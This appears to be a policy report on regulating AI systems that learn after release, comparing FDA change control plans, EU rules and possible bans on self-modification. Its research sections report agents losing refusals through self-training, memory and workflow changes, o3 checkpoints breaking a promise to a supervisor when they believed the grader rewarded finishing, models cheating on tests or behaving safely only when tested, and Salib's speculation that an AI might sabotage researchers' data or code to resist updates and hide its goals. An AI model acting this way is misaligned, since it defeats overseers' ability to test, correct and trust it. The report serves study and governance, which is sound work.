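- A description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes and how often the manufacturer expects to make them. It also states whether software or people will put them into effect, and whether they will apply to every device or differ between hospitals or patients.
- A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance, keeps test data separate from training data, and covers how the manufacturer will inform users and monitor the device.
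- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

Testing should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Suppose a device's sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, may fall by at most 1.5 percentage points, and each update lowers it by 0.5. Every update would pass a comparison with the previous version, but the fourth would fail a comparison with the original.

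Afdideh and colleagues built software that makes this kind of comparison. They tested it on a model that predicts sepsis. The original version had a sensitivity of 72.3%, and a later version, trained on data the researchers had deliberately contaminated, scored 70.2%. This was above the minimum of 66%, but the fall of 2.1 points exceeded the tolerance of 1.5, so the software sent the update for clinical review. The researchers chose these thresholds for illustration, and a real device would need limits based on the harm that errors could cause.

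The FDA's guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, its device may become "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seek to seize the device or obtain a court order.

### Retraining a patient monitor

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart activity and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms without missing many more emergencies.

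The plan requires a statistically significant reduction in false alarms and "non-inferior" sensitivity, meaning that the test must rule out a fall in sensitivity larger than a set margin. The FDA gives no figures, so suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and the new model's measured sensitivity is 0.5 points lower than the original's. If the test puts the true change between −1.4 and +0.4 points, the model passes on sensitivity. If a smaller test puts it between −2.6 and +1.6 points, the model fails, because a fall of more than 2 points remains possible.

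When the retrained model passes, the manufacturer documents the change, updates the labelling, informs users and releases the model without needing to make a new submission.

In a second version of the example, the retrained model has the same false alarm rate and sensitivity as before, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now also predict instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the manufacturer must make a new submission, because the plan included neither the ability nor a way to test it.

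The weights change in both versions, so the weight-change test would not distinguish them. The second also shows that an update can add an ability without affecting the measures in the plan. The manufacturer found this ability only because it noticed something that those measures did not show.

A manufacturer also has to follow the method in its plan. In another example, software that recommends ventilator settings needs a new submission because its manufacturer makes a planned change but judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

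### Few plans and no clear case of continuous learning

The guidance allows plans for automatic device updates, which the FDA also calls "continuous learning", and suggests that manufacturers set limits on what these updates can change. In all six of its worked examples, however, the manufacturer develops and tests the change.

There seems to be no well-documented case of an authorised device that keeps retraining itself on patient data without the manufacturer checking each version. In October 2026, Afdideh and colleagues still described marketed AI devices as generally locked after authorisation. A change control plan usually lets a manufacturer replace one locked model with another.

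Even these plans are uncommon. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. Of those plans, 72% included all four elements that the researchers looked for. They concluded that unidentified barriers were discouraging manufacturers from using the plans. Use may be growing. In the second quarter of 2026, 12 of 86 authorisations referred to a plan, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), but the two counts may not be directly comparable.

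China is stricter about learning in use. Its regulator requires medical algorithms to stay locked, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. If retraining on new data changes performance by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version, it counts as a major change and needs regulatory review. This resembles a capability-gain test but also covers losses. One technical weakness is that statistical significance depends on the number of test cases. An increase in accuracy from 90% to 91% would probably not be significant with 1,000 test cases for each version, but it would be with 100,000.

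### Purpose, compute and planned changes

The European and American rules differ in what they compare:

| | EU high-risk systems | EU general-purpose models | FDA change control plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main criterion | Compliance and intended purpose, with an exception for planned changes | An outside company's training compute, as a share of the original's | Whether the change and its tests follow the authorised plan |
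| Developer's own updates | No new assessment if they stay within limits assessed in advance | Always part of the same model | No new submission if they follow the plan |
| Beyond the limit | New conformity assessment | The outside company becomes a provider | Usually a new submission |
| When the rule applies | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025 | Since December 2022 |

The EU's purpose rule can cover a risky new use that requires no training, but it works only if the provider has defined a purpose. The compute rule is easier to apply because it needs only two numbers, though they don't show what the model learned. The FDA's approach gives the most direct evidence about each update, but someone has to design suitable tests before training.

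Europe has no full equivalent of the FDA's plans. Afdideh and colleagues note that the AI Act permits predetermined changes, but medical device manufacturers must also comply with the EU's separate device law, and no EU instrument sets up a pathway like the FDA's.

### Can a general model have a change control plan?

Planning changes in advance is easier for a product with one job. The patient monitor's manufacturer can set limits on false alarms and missed emergencies. A chatbot does thousands of tasks, and training it on one can affect others, as Betley and colleagues found when they trained models on insecure code.

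CERRE's related criticism of the AI Act is that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment that defines their purpose, so there is no assessed baseline for comparing later versions. Agents add to the difficulty because an office assistant might begin to compare job candidates as part of a larger task, even though nobody deployed it for recruitment.

Narrow products can have similar problems when they work together. In CERRE's hospital example, one system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive its alarms should be. The provider of the first system retrains it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Its estimates now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

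CERRE proposes adapting the rules. The Commission could explain when a general-purpose system becomes high-risk and require periodic checks on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. CERRE acknowledges that these checks would add to companies' costs and recommends keeping routine updates exempt. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, CERRE members that supported or contributed to the project, would benefit from that exemption, but CERRE says its research is independent.

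Another possible reply is that the developer of a general model need not predict every effect of an update. Its plan could instead commit it to a set of tests and limits, and to withholding any version that failed. Such a commitment on sycophancy might have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. But this kind of plan works better for keeping known behaviour within limits than for finding unexpected abilities, and developers have far more of those to look for in a general model than in a patient monitor.

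## Changed goals, sudden capability gains and untested versions: the evidence for each danger

People who want to restrict learning in general AI systems worry that an update might change the goals a system pursues, make it suddenly much more capable, or put an untested version into service. A restriction that deals with one of these dangers may do little about another.

### Agents that improved themselves and stopped refusing

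*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines how self-improvement affects an agent's safety. "Misevolution" is the paper's term for harmful changes that arise from the agent's own learning, unlike emergent misalignment, which researchers have produced with deliberately flawed training examples. The study covers changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the series of steps it follows on each task).

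To study weight updates, the researchers compared published models before and after self-training. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model writes coding problems, solves them, and learns from whether its solutions work when run. In another, AgentGen, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on planning tasks set in invented environments. Every model trained with either method did worse on safety tests afterward. The researchers also ran Absolute-Zero's training on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them every 10 steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

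A third system, SEAgent, operates a computer and practises on tasks based on its recent failures. After this practice, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

The self-training data did not need to contain anything openly harmful. Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training changes a model only superficially, so later training easily erodes its effects. An extra round of safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

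These results show a loss of caution more clearly than a change of goals. A model that starts helping with harmful requests may simply have become more obedient. Some of the Absolute-Zero models were base models, which developers hadn't yet trained to act as assistants, so they had less caution to lose. AgentGen's decline is stronger evidence of lost caution because AgentGen started from a model that Meta had trained to follow instructions.

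An agent can become less likely to refuse harmful requests without any weight update. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, work through three rounds of software problems and write down the strategies it had learned. With these notes in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

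Changing the workflow had a similar effect. An automatic search for a better way to solve coding problems produced a workflow that generates three answers and combines them into one. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the last step favoured detailed answers. More detailed malware can also do more harm. A ban on weight changes would have allowed both the notes and the new workflow.

### Siding with the grader

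It is harder to find out whether training has changed a model's goals. When the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, rewards the intended behaviour, a model that seeks high scores behaves like one that tries to do what its developer intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

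They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the company's leaders prefer single ones. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where R is how often a copy uses double quotation marks (f), G is the grader's preference and D is the developer's. If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second 40%, the model sides with the grader by 30 percentage points.

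Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, on average across 14 coding tests. When the documents instead set users against the company's leaders, or either of them against EU law, the results changed much less during training. The later checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

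A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

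The late checkpoint was the more honest of the two when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. It could therefore appear safer than the early one in a test that seemed to reward honesty.

Højmark and colleagues studied only one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. On two of their four main coding tests, the increase in reward-seeking was smaller and less certain. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find it. Reinforcement learning can apparently increase reward-seeking, but doesn't always.

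All of o3's training in this study took place before release, so a ban on later learning would not have affected it. The result matters for learning after release because Composer's live training is also reinforcement learning, and its rewards have already contained loopholes. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. In an experiment like the one with quotation marks, but using a different feature of code, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other, which was based on Kimi K2.5. A model that exploits one loophole may therefore learn a more general tendency to seek reward.

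### How an unrewarded habit spreads

Training can also spread a habit that the reward never mentions. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

where z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is how strongly training reinforces the answer, and a bar marks an average. The covariance is positive if training tends to reinforce answers that have the trait.

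Suppose half of a model's programs pass their tests. Boasts about the code appear in 60% of the answers that pass and 40% of those that fail, or 50% overall. If training copies only the passing answers, w is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. The covariance is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05 and the average of w is 0.5, so boasting rises by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%, even though answers were selected only for passing the tests.

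The paper first demonstrates the effect in a simple simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. The reward depended on a hidden quality score. Traits became more common if they correlated with high quality and rarer if they correlated with poor quality.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make reward-seeking more common, because working out what the grader rewards earns high scores on many different tasks. Live users' requests vary widely, so the same may apply to products that learn from them, though this would also depend on the reward.

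Ordinary performance scores may not reveal such changes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as behaving safely only in situations that resembled tests. In some cases, the usual score held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also became harder to remove once a model had learned them, which is a reason to restore an earlier checkpoint instead of trying to correct the model with more training.

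Testing before release is the best general safeguard against changed goals. Shao and colleagues used existing safety tests to find the loss of caution, so a developer could have found it too. Reward-seeking is harder to catch because the model may behave well when it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Tests for it need to change the model's beliefs or examine its internal workings as well as its answers. A duty to roll back updates helps only after someone notices the problem. The case for a ban is strongest where no reliable test exists, but the ban would also have to cover the same training before release.

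### Small updates and large jumps

None of the updates to released products described so far produced a large, general jump in ability. Composer's live training brought modest gains, while the next full release appears to have brought much larger ones.

Researchers have recorded bigger jumps on narrow tasks. The score of Kongsilp's simulated shopping model rose almost fivefold in a week of nightly training on true outcomes, then levelled off. The household agent that edited its own weights kept only one improvement in four nights. In both cases, a successful update did not lead to a series of further gains.

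This evidence can't rule out jumps in commercial systems, because Cursor and YouTube haven't published the effect of each update to Composer or PLUM. There is also a simple way for a small improvement to have a large effect. Suppose an agent needs 50 correct steps in a row to complete a task, and succeeds at each step with probability p. Its chance of finishing is

$$p^{50}$$

Suppose an agent must complete 50 steps in a row, and a mistake on any step fails the task. If it has a 95% chance of getting each step right, it finishes the task about 8% of the time. If that chance rises to 98%, it finishes about 36% of the time. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 3 percentage points, even though success on the whole task more than quadrupled. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so the effect may be smaller in practice. Still, evaluators looking for dangerous jumps in capability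 should test long tasks as well as short questions.

Large gains don't require new weights either. In the Sokoban experiment by Dong and colleagues at Microsoft, putting written lessons in the prompt produced about three-quarters of the improvement the model showed after its first round of training. A capability limit that applied only to weight changes would not have covered that part.

To guard against sudden capability gains, developers should test each new version before anyone uses it, including their own staff. Requiring them to roll back a bad update offers little protection, since restoring an old checkpoint can't undo a cyberattack or recover stolen data. A ban on self-modification makes most sense when a system could gain dangerous abilities faster than people could test for them, as in the second threshold proposed by Clymer and colleagues. For most products that now learn from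 users, a ban would block many minor improvements to prevent a jump in capability that nobody has yet observed.

### Would an AI avoid improving itself?

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that a capable AI would often have good reason not to improve itself. A more capable successor might have different goals, and would then threaten the original AI for the same reasons that advanced AI might threaten people. Many accounts of AI risk instead assume that a capable AI would improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib uses words such as "fear" as metaphors for how a system that pursues goals would act.

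One of Salib's examples is an AI trained to make paper clips. During training, it may have learned to value bending metal, which usually earned a reward. If it trains a successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting metal produces more paper clips and learn to value casting instead. By the original AI's standards, the successor is a failure, because it uses up metal that the original could have bent. The original would have difficulty passing on its own learned goals, because they are spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret.

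The argument depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and making sure that an improved version keeps its goals. Salib expects AIs to gain them in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved the problem of preserving goals. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore recognise the danger before it knew how to avoid it, and would hold off on improving itself. Salib predicts that progress would then level off for a time, at least if AIs had any influence over it.

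AIs might also race one another to improve, as companies do now. Salib thinks they could avoid this more easily than people can, because they might show each other their code and only a few would be advanced enough to matter at first.

One objection to Salib's argument is that an AI may recognise a risk without acting on it. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain why misaligned AI is dangerous to other AIs. Yet the maintenance agents in Irregular's experiments sometimes replaced their own model without being asked to. Those agents may not have had stable goals to protect, in which case Salib's argument doesn't apply to them.

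Salib's argument is even less reassuring about updates that a system doesn't choose. Cursor decides when Composer trains, and an ad ranker isn't aware of its goals. Salib excludes systems without that awareness from the argument, and says it is a serious danger for people to use them to improve AI. Salib expects accidental improvement to stop once the AI recognises the risk, but that assumes the AI can stop it.

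A capable AI might instead resist being updated. Salib says that an AI that allowed further training could end up with goals that conflict with its present ones, and suggests that AIs might corrupt researchers' data or add bugs to their code to stop people from building better AI. A chatbot or coding agent that learns from its users writes part of its own training data, so it could influence the update. Højmark and colleagues note that a model could seek a grader's approval to avoid modification. If Salib is right, updates imposed on such a system could still make it more capable, but could also give it a reason to hide its goals.

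### One test, one checkpoint

An evaluation describes the version tested. A test of the early o3 checkpoint would have shown that the model's beliefs about the grader changed its promise-breaking by 16 points. Later in the same run, the difference was 78 points.

Approving the training procedure doesn't guarantee what it will produce either. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter model rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the ratings as rewards. Zhong ran the training 60 times with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order. In half of the runs, Zhong asked the model to rate its answer, and in the other half, Zhong told it that it could use the rating to shape itself. All 60 trained models differed somewhat. Some claimed to have feelings, one sounded like a party loyalist, and another learned to announce that its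 answer deserved full marks.

Zhong calls this a toy project, and it is an extreme case because the training relied almost entirely on the model's own ratings. Rewarding a model for code that passes tests would probably give more consistent results. The experiment is still a warning against approving a schedule of self-rewarded training without testing each resulting model.

Some failures also appear only after a system has been in use for a while. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent whose weights stayed fixed but which kept a memory of 100 rounds of work, and they tested it every 10 rounds. Tests found nothing wrong through round 50, but the agent's safety collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings.

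### Testing time and update time

How long testing takes depends on what is being tested. Cursor can run coding benchmarks within its five-hour cycle. After fully releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI needed about two days of monitoring to be sure something was wrong. Cursor would produce nine or ten versions of Composer in that time.

If a thorough evaluation took a week (a hypothetical figure), many versions could appear before the results for the first one arrived.

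| System | Time between updates | New versions during a one-week test |
|---|---|---|
| Monolith's embeddings | About a minute | About 10,000 |
| Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | 84 to 112 |
| Composer | About 5 hours | About 34 |
| Kongsilp's simulated adapters | One night | 7 |
| A medical device retrained monthly | One month | None or one |

Højmark and colleagues' method gives an idea of what a serious test of goals requires. For each o3 checkpoint, they trained 36 altered copies on about 20 million tokens each, then collected roughly 300 answers from each copy on each of 14 tests, or about 150,000 answers in total. Repeating this at Composer's pace would mean training more than 170 copies a day. A company could run many of these tests in parallel, but the researchers had to adjust the method extensively before it worked reliably. They warn that a negative result on a new model might only mean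 that the test had failed.

A developer could keep training privately and release only versions that had passed the full evaluation. This would work well for a model that learns from a stored dataset but badly for Tab, because each of Tab's updates needs users' reactions to the latest version. A one-week test before every release would cut Tab from at least 12 updates a day to less than one a week.

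### Repeated tests and rollback

Shao and colleagues propose a checklist for agents that change themselves. Before a changed part goes into use, software would run safety tests on it. After release, the developer would monitor the agent for unusual actions and keep generating new tests to look for harmful behaviour. Any attempt to change the agent's basic goals or safety limits would trigger a human review. The developer would also log every change and keep safe versions to return to. The researchers present these measures as necessary but not sufficient, and they haven't tested the checklist as a whole.

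The checklist rightly covers tools as well as weights. When Shao and colleagues had eight leading models create tools and reuse them on a second task, the models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In another experiment, agents had to decide whether to adopt software projects that contained hidden malicious code. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of them. Asking that model to check for safety first raised its refusal rate, but only to 69%.

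Højmark and colleagues suggest that a version of their measure could give an early warning during training. If a model suddenly sides with the grader more often, the grader might be rewarding something the developers didn't intend. Developers could use such a rise to decide when to pause for a fuller evaluation, though the researchers say the idea needs more work.

A company could combine these proposals by giving every update a short automatic test and running the full evaluation at fixed intervals. It could also run the full evaluation after an incident, or whenever the system had drifted more than a set distance from the last fully tested version. The measure of drift would have to include changes in behaviour, since a small adapter can have broad effects.

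How much testing a new version needs depends on the damage it could do before anyone noticed. For a video recommender, basic checks and a duty to roll back quickly may be enough. An agent that can attack computers or conduct AI research needs a full test before use, even if this slows its learning. A ban on weight updates would guarantee that the weights in use were the ones tested, but the agent's memory and tools could still change.

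For the same reason, a rollback duty should cover everything that persists. Restoring the customer-service agent's earlier weights would have achieved nothing, because its weights had not changed. Its operator would have had to find the record of the refund in the agent's memory and delete it.

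## Where a ban could draw the line: changed weights, self-produced training signals or capability gains

This table applies the three tests to the seven kinds of system. "Yes" means that, under the test, an update would count as self-modification or, in the last column, would be banned.

| System | Weight-change test | Own-output test | Capability-gain test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters, ad rankers and recommenders | Yes, if a filter's word probabilities count as weights | Depends on whether choosing what people see counts | Probably not, because updates mostly keep the models current |
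| Cursor's coding models | Yes, new weights every few hours | Yes, if answers that users judge count | Probably not for one update, unknown for a year of them |
| Chatbots trained on users' reactions | Yes for BlenderBot 3x and GPT-4o, unknown for Tay | Yes, if answers that users judge count | Probably not, even for the flattering GPT-4o |
| Personal adapters | Yes, unless the rule exempts added weights | Usually not, because the user's own history supplies the signal | Usually not, though small adapters can have broad effects |
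| Models with layers that train while they answer | Yes, unless only lasting changes count | Yes, the model computes its own targets | No, any gain disappears with the text |
| Models that write their own training data | Yes, once released | Yes, the model writes what it learns from | Depends, with large gains so far only on narrow tests |
| Continued pretraining on new text | Yes, but not for a new model trained from scratch | Hard to tell, because web pages include chatbots' text | Not for a news refresh, perhaps for training on code |

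Each test is a proxy that an inspector can check in place of the danger itself. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on laws about new technology, describes proxies as overinclusive when they cover conduct that lawmakers had no reason to stop, and underinclusive when they miss conduct lawmakers wanted to stop. Some error can be worth accepting. For example, a speed limit of 55 mph is easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60.

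### Changed weights

A ban on changing weights takes one sentence to write, and an inspector can check compliance by comparing the running model's weights with the released file. The inspector doesn't need a benchmark, the training data or a view on which skills are dangerous. The check has to use the running model's weights because In-Cell Learning changes those but not the released file.

The rule would stop much harmless learning. The email program Thunderbird could no longer learn what its user considers junk, and ad-ranking models would fall behind changes in users' interests. Nevada made a similar mistake in 2011 with the first American law on driverless cars. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature had to repeal the law and write a more detailed definition.

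The test also misses improvements that leave a system's own weights alone. Agents can change their behaviour through notes and tools, and they can build other models. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes how the computer scientist Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The system did so after a single general instruction. When Conitzer asked for a better version, it tried and evaluated various changes, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the system that built it, but a company could give the same system much more computing power, still without changing that system's weights.

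*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a group of AI agents, people and automated evaluators can produce recursive improvement without any one AI rewriting itself, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model with no human in the loop. Over four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and methods, launched training runs and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the top human entry scored 0.87. A company could use such a system before every release without breaking a rule against changing weights after release.

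Developers could also exploit the word "release" by giving every update a new name and calling it a new model. At one update every five hours, Composer would become about 1,750 models a year, and none of them would change after its release. The Soviet Union used a similar loophole after agreeing with the United States in 1967 not to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. It developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they didn't count as being "in orbit".

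### Self-produced training signals

The own-output test is closest to what people usually mean by a system modifying itself. Its scope depends on which uses of a system's output the law counts.

A test based on self-produced training signals covers ad rankers and even a bank's loan model if a system only has to influence what its developer observes. If somebody must score the system's output, the test no longer covers the loan model but still covers Composer and GPT-4o. If the system itself must supply the target or the score, the test covers SEAL and Kimi K3's fast weights but little of what companies now learn from their users.

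If a ban counted every model output that somebody scores as a self-produced training signal, it would prohibit all on-policy reinforcement learning. Tab could not learn that a suggestion annoys people, even though people supply every judgement. A limit on the share of self-written text wouldn't solve this, because the model writes all the suggestions in Tab's training. A user may contribute only a single keystroke, but that keystroke determines whether a suggestion becomes more or less likely.

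The narrowest version is easy to evade. In 1992, the US Congress required makers of digital music recorders to pay royalties, but its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. A court later found that the law didn't cover the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied music from hard drives. The court acknowledged that any recorder could avoid the law by passing the music through a computer. A developer could similarly pass a training signal through another model, by having two chatbots write each other's training data or having one grade the other's answers. Extending the test to signals from any AI would close this gap, but it would also stop Kuaishou from using its large language model to guide the smaller model that recommends ads.

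A narrower test could use Chen and colleagues' distinction between "bounded self-refinement", which improves a system against a fixed evaluator outside it, and open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or the mechanism for improvement. The result would depend on who controls the evaluator. SEAL and Composer would pass, because SEAL's reward comes from questions with known answers and Cursor's engineers design Composer's reward. A system that rewrote its own definition of a good answer would fail. The test would probably do little to restrict current products, since nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed is bounded. But an inspector would need access to the developer's training code and records to apply it.

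A developer could try to satisfy the test by having an engineer approve every new evaluator. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group of experts at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead, but soon found that they needed a clearer definition of the term. They asked whether a process would still count if people carried out some of the steps, or if people only supplied hardware and approved the AI's proposals.

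Conitzer worries that the people giving approval might stop understanding the process but let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". An approval rule would therefore need to state what the engineer must examine and allow enough time to do it.

### Capability gains

Most people who propose these bans fear what AI systems might become able to do, and a capability-gain test addresses this directly. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement as improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on a task. A sensible test would measure only a few skills, such as AI research and hacking, because a limit on every kind of gain would also restrict improvements like a medical device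 missing fewer emergencies.

There is no agreed way to measure some of the most important skills. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework for relying on measurements of recursive self-improvement and loss of control when neither has an agreed evaluation method. It notes that the framework would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop these methods later, together with the companies under evaluation. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that the technical literature offers no method for showing that a training loop is not improving itself past a set threshold.

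Even with a good benchmark, a limit on each update would let small gains build up. If every update raises a score by 1%, the score after n updates is

$$S_n = S_0 \times 1.01^n$$

If each update raises the score by 1%, the score doubles after about 70 updates (1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2.01). At Composer's pace this would take 15 days, although there is no evidence that its updates improve it that quickly. A rule that banned gains of more than 2% per update would allow all of these updates. A rule that capped the total gain at 10% over a fixed baseline would block the tenth update, which brings the total to 10.5%.

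A fixed baseline also makes gains easier to detect. Suppose the original model answers half of a test's questions correctly and one update raises this to 50.5%. If each version answers a separate random sample, each sample needs about 80,000 questions for the difference to be twice its standard error. After ten updates the score is 55.2%, and about 730 questions per version are enough.

The law would have to specify when the baseline resets. If renaming a model were enough to reset it, a developer could rename the model after nine updates and start again. A safer rule would reset the baseline only after a full outside evaluation. A developer could also raise the baseline score by training the original model on questions similar to the test's, which would make later gains look small.

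The size of a capability gain also depends on the scale used to measure it. Raising a score from 90% to 95% is a gain of less than 6%, but it halves the number of errors. Scores can also rise without any useful improvement. During A-Evolve-Training, candidate models reached record scores on the system's internal measure but did no better on the external target. The system detected this and began to count such scores against a candidate. A regulator that relied on the internal measure might have banned those candidates even though they had not improved on the external target.

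*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to monitor how gains change from one cycle to the next. It argues that improvement becomes self-amplifying when a system crosses a stability boundary, not when it reaches a particular level of intelligence. The boundary depends on a "reproduction number", which compares the further progress an improvement generates with the growing difficulty of making progress.

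In a simplified example, a capability gain of 1 unit leads to a gain of 0.8 in the next cycle, then 0.64, and so on. The total approaches 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 units. If each gain is instead 1.1 times the previous one, the total passes 57 units after 20 cycles and keeps growing. A ban could therefore depend on whether successive gains are getting larger. But the two processes look similar at first. After three cycles the totals are 2.4 and 3.3, and measurement error could easily hide the difference.

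*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in the US Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

### Why not ban the outcome itself?

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a technology lawyer argues against a ban that would avoid all three tests by covering any AI that might cause human extinction. The lawyer argues that it would fail because a rule defined by a catastrophe can't apply until the catastrophe has happened. The lawyer would instead ban precursors, as nuclear agreements do when they set limits of 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. Possible precursors for AI include the ability to copy itself without help,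 acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. Developers would be liable for crossing a line whatever their intentions.

The lawyer wants precise lines because companies exploit vague ones, much as multinationals avoid tax without breaking the law. But *can we rely on law*, an essay on AI regulation, argues that companies can always game rules set in advance. They have evaded export controls, for example, by keeping products just below a threshold or redesigning them.

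The argument supports a capability test over a ban on outcomes, but the test's main weakness is that its result depends on how it is run. A model's score on a hacking test varies with its tools, its instructions and how many attempts it gets, whereas a kilogram of plutonium weighs the same whoever measures it. Whether a model's weights have changed depends much less on who checks, but it is a much poorer sign of danger than a capability score.

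A precise rule is also of little use if it covers the wrong thing. A commenter on the lawyer's essay gave the example of the American assault weapons ban, which listed specific models and features. The commenter said that many of these features affected only a gun's appearance and that more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. A ban on all weight changes could similarly stop spam filters from learning while still allowing AI agents to design their successors.

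Others who replied questioned whether a ban needs such exact lines. The lawyer was partly answering *what could a policy banning agi look like*, an earlier post on whether the difficulty of defining dangerous AI is really a fatal problem for a ban. The lawyer argued that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about this kind of AI.

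A commenter who works in Tokyo described a different approach, in which Japan's tax authority penalises companies that follow the wording of the law but violate its spirit. The authority also publishes answers to companies' questions, though these don't bind it if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. An AI regulator with similar powers could refuse to accept 1,750 renamed versions of Composer as separate models. The lawyer replied that companies might move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules.

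Another commenter would start with a definition that is too broad and narrow it as people learn more. This protects against unknown dangers, but it would also ban harmless products that learn until lawmakers exempted them. A more specific version would ban everything except "verifiably incapable" systems, such as those trained only on narrow data like protein structures. A critic objected that the same reasoning would classify a glass of tap water as a nuclear weapon. The reply was that simple exemptions can handle such cases, since nothing lighter than a kilogram can be a nuclear weapon. Such exemptions work well for spam filters and ad rankers, whose outputs are too limited for a cyberattack, but not for chatbots or coding agents.

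Some proposals let the government act on the threat of an outcome, before any harm occurs. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, the government could block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The lawyer's point about timing doesn't apply to this rule, but someone would have to predict the damage each version might do. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

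### Combining the tests

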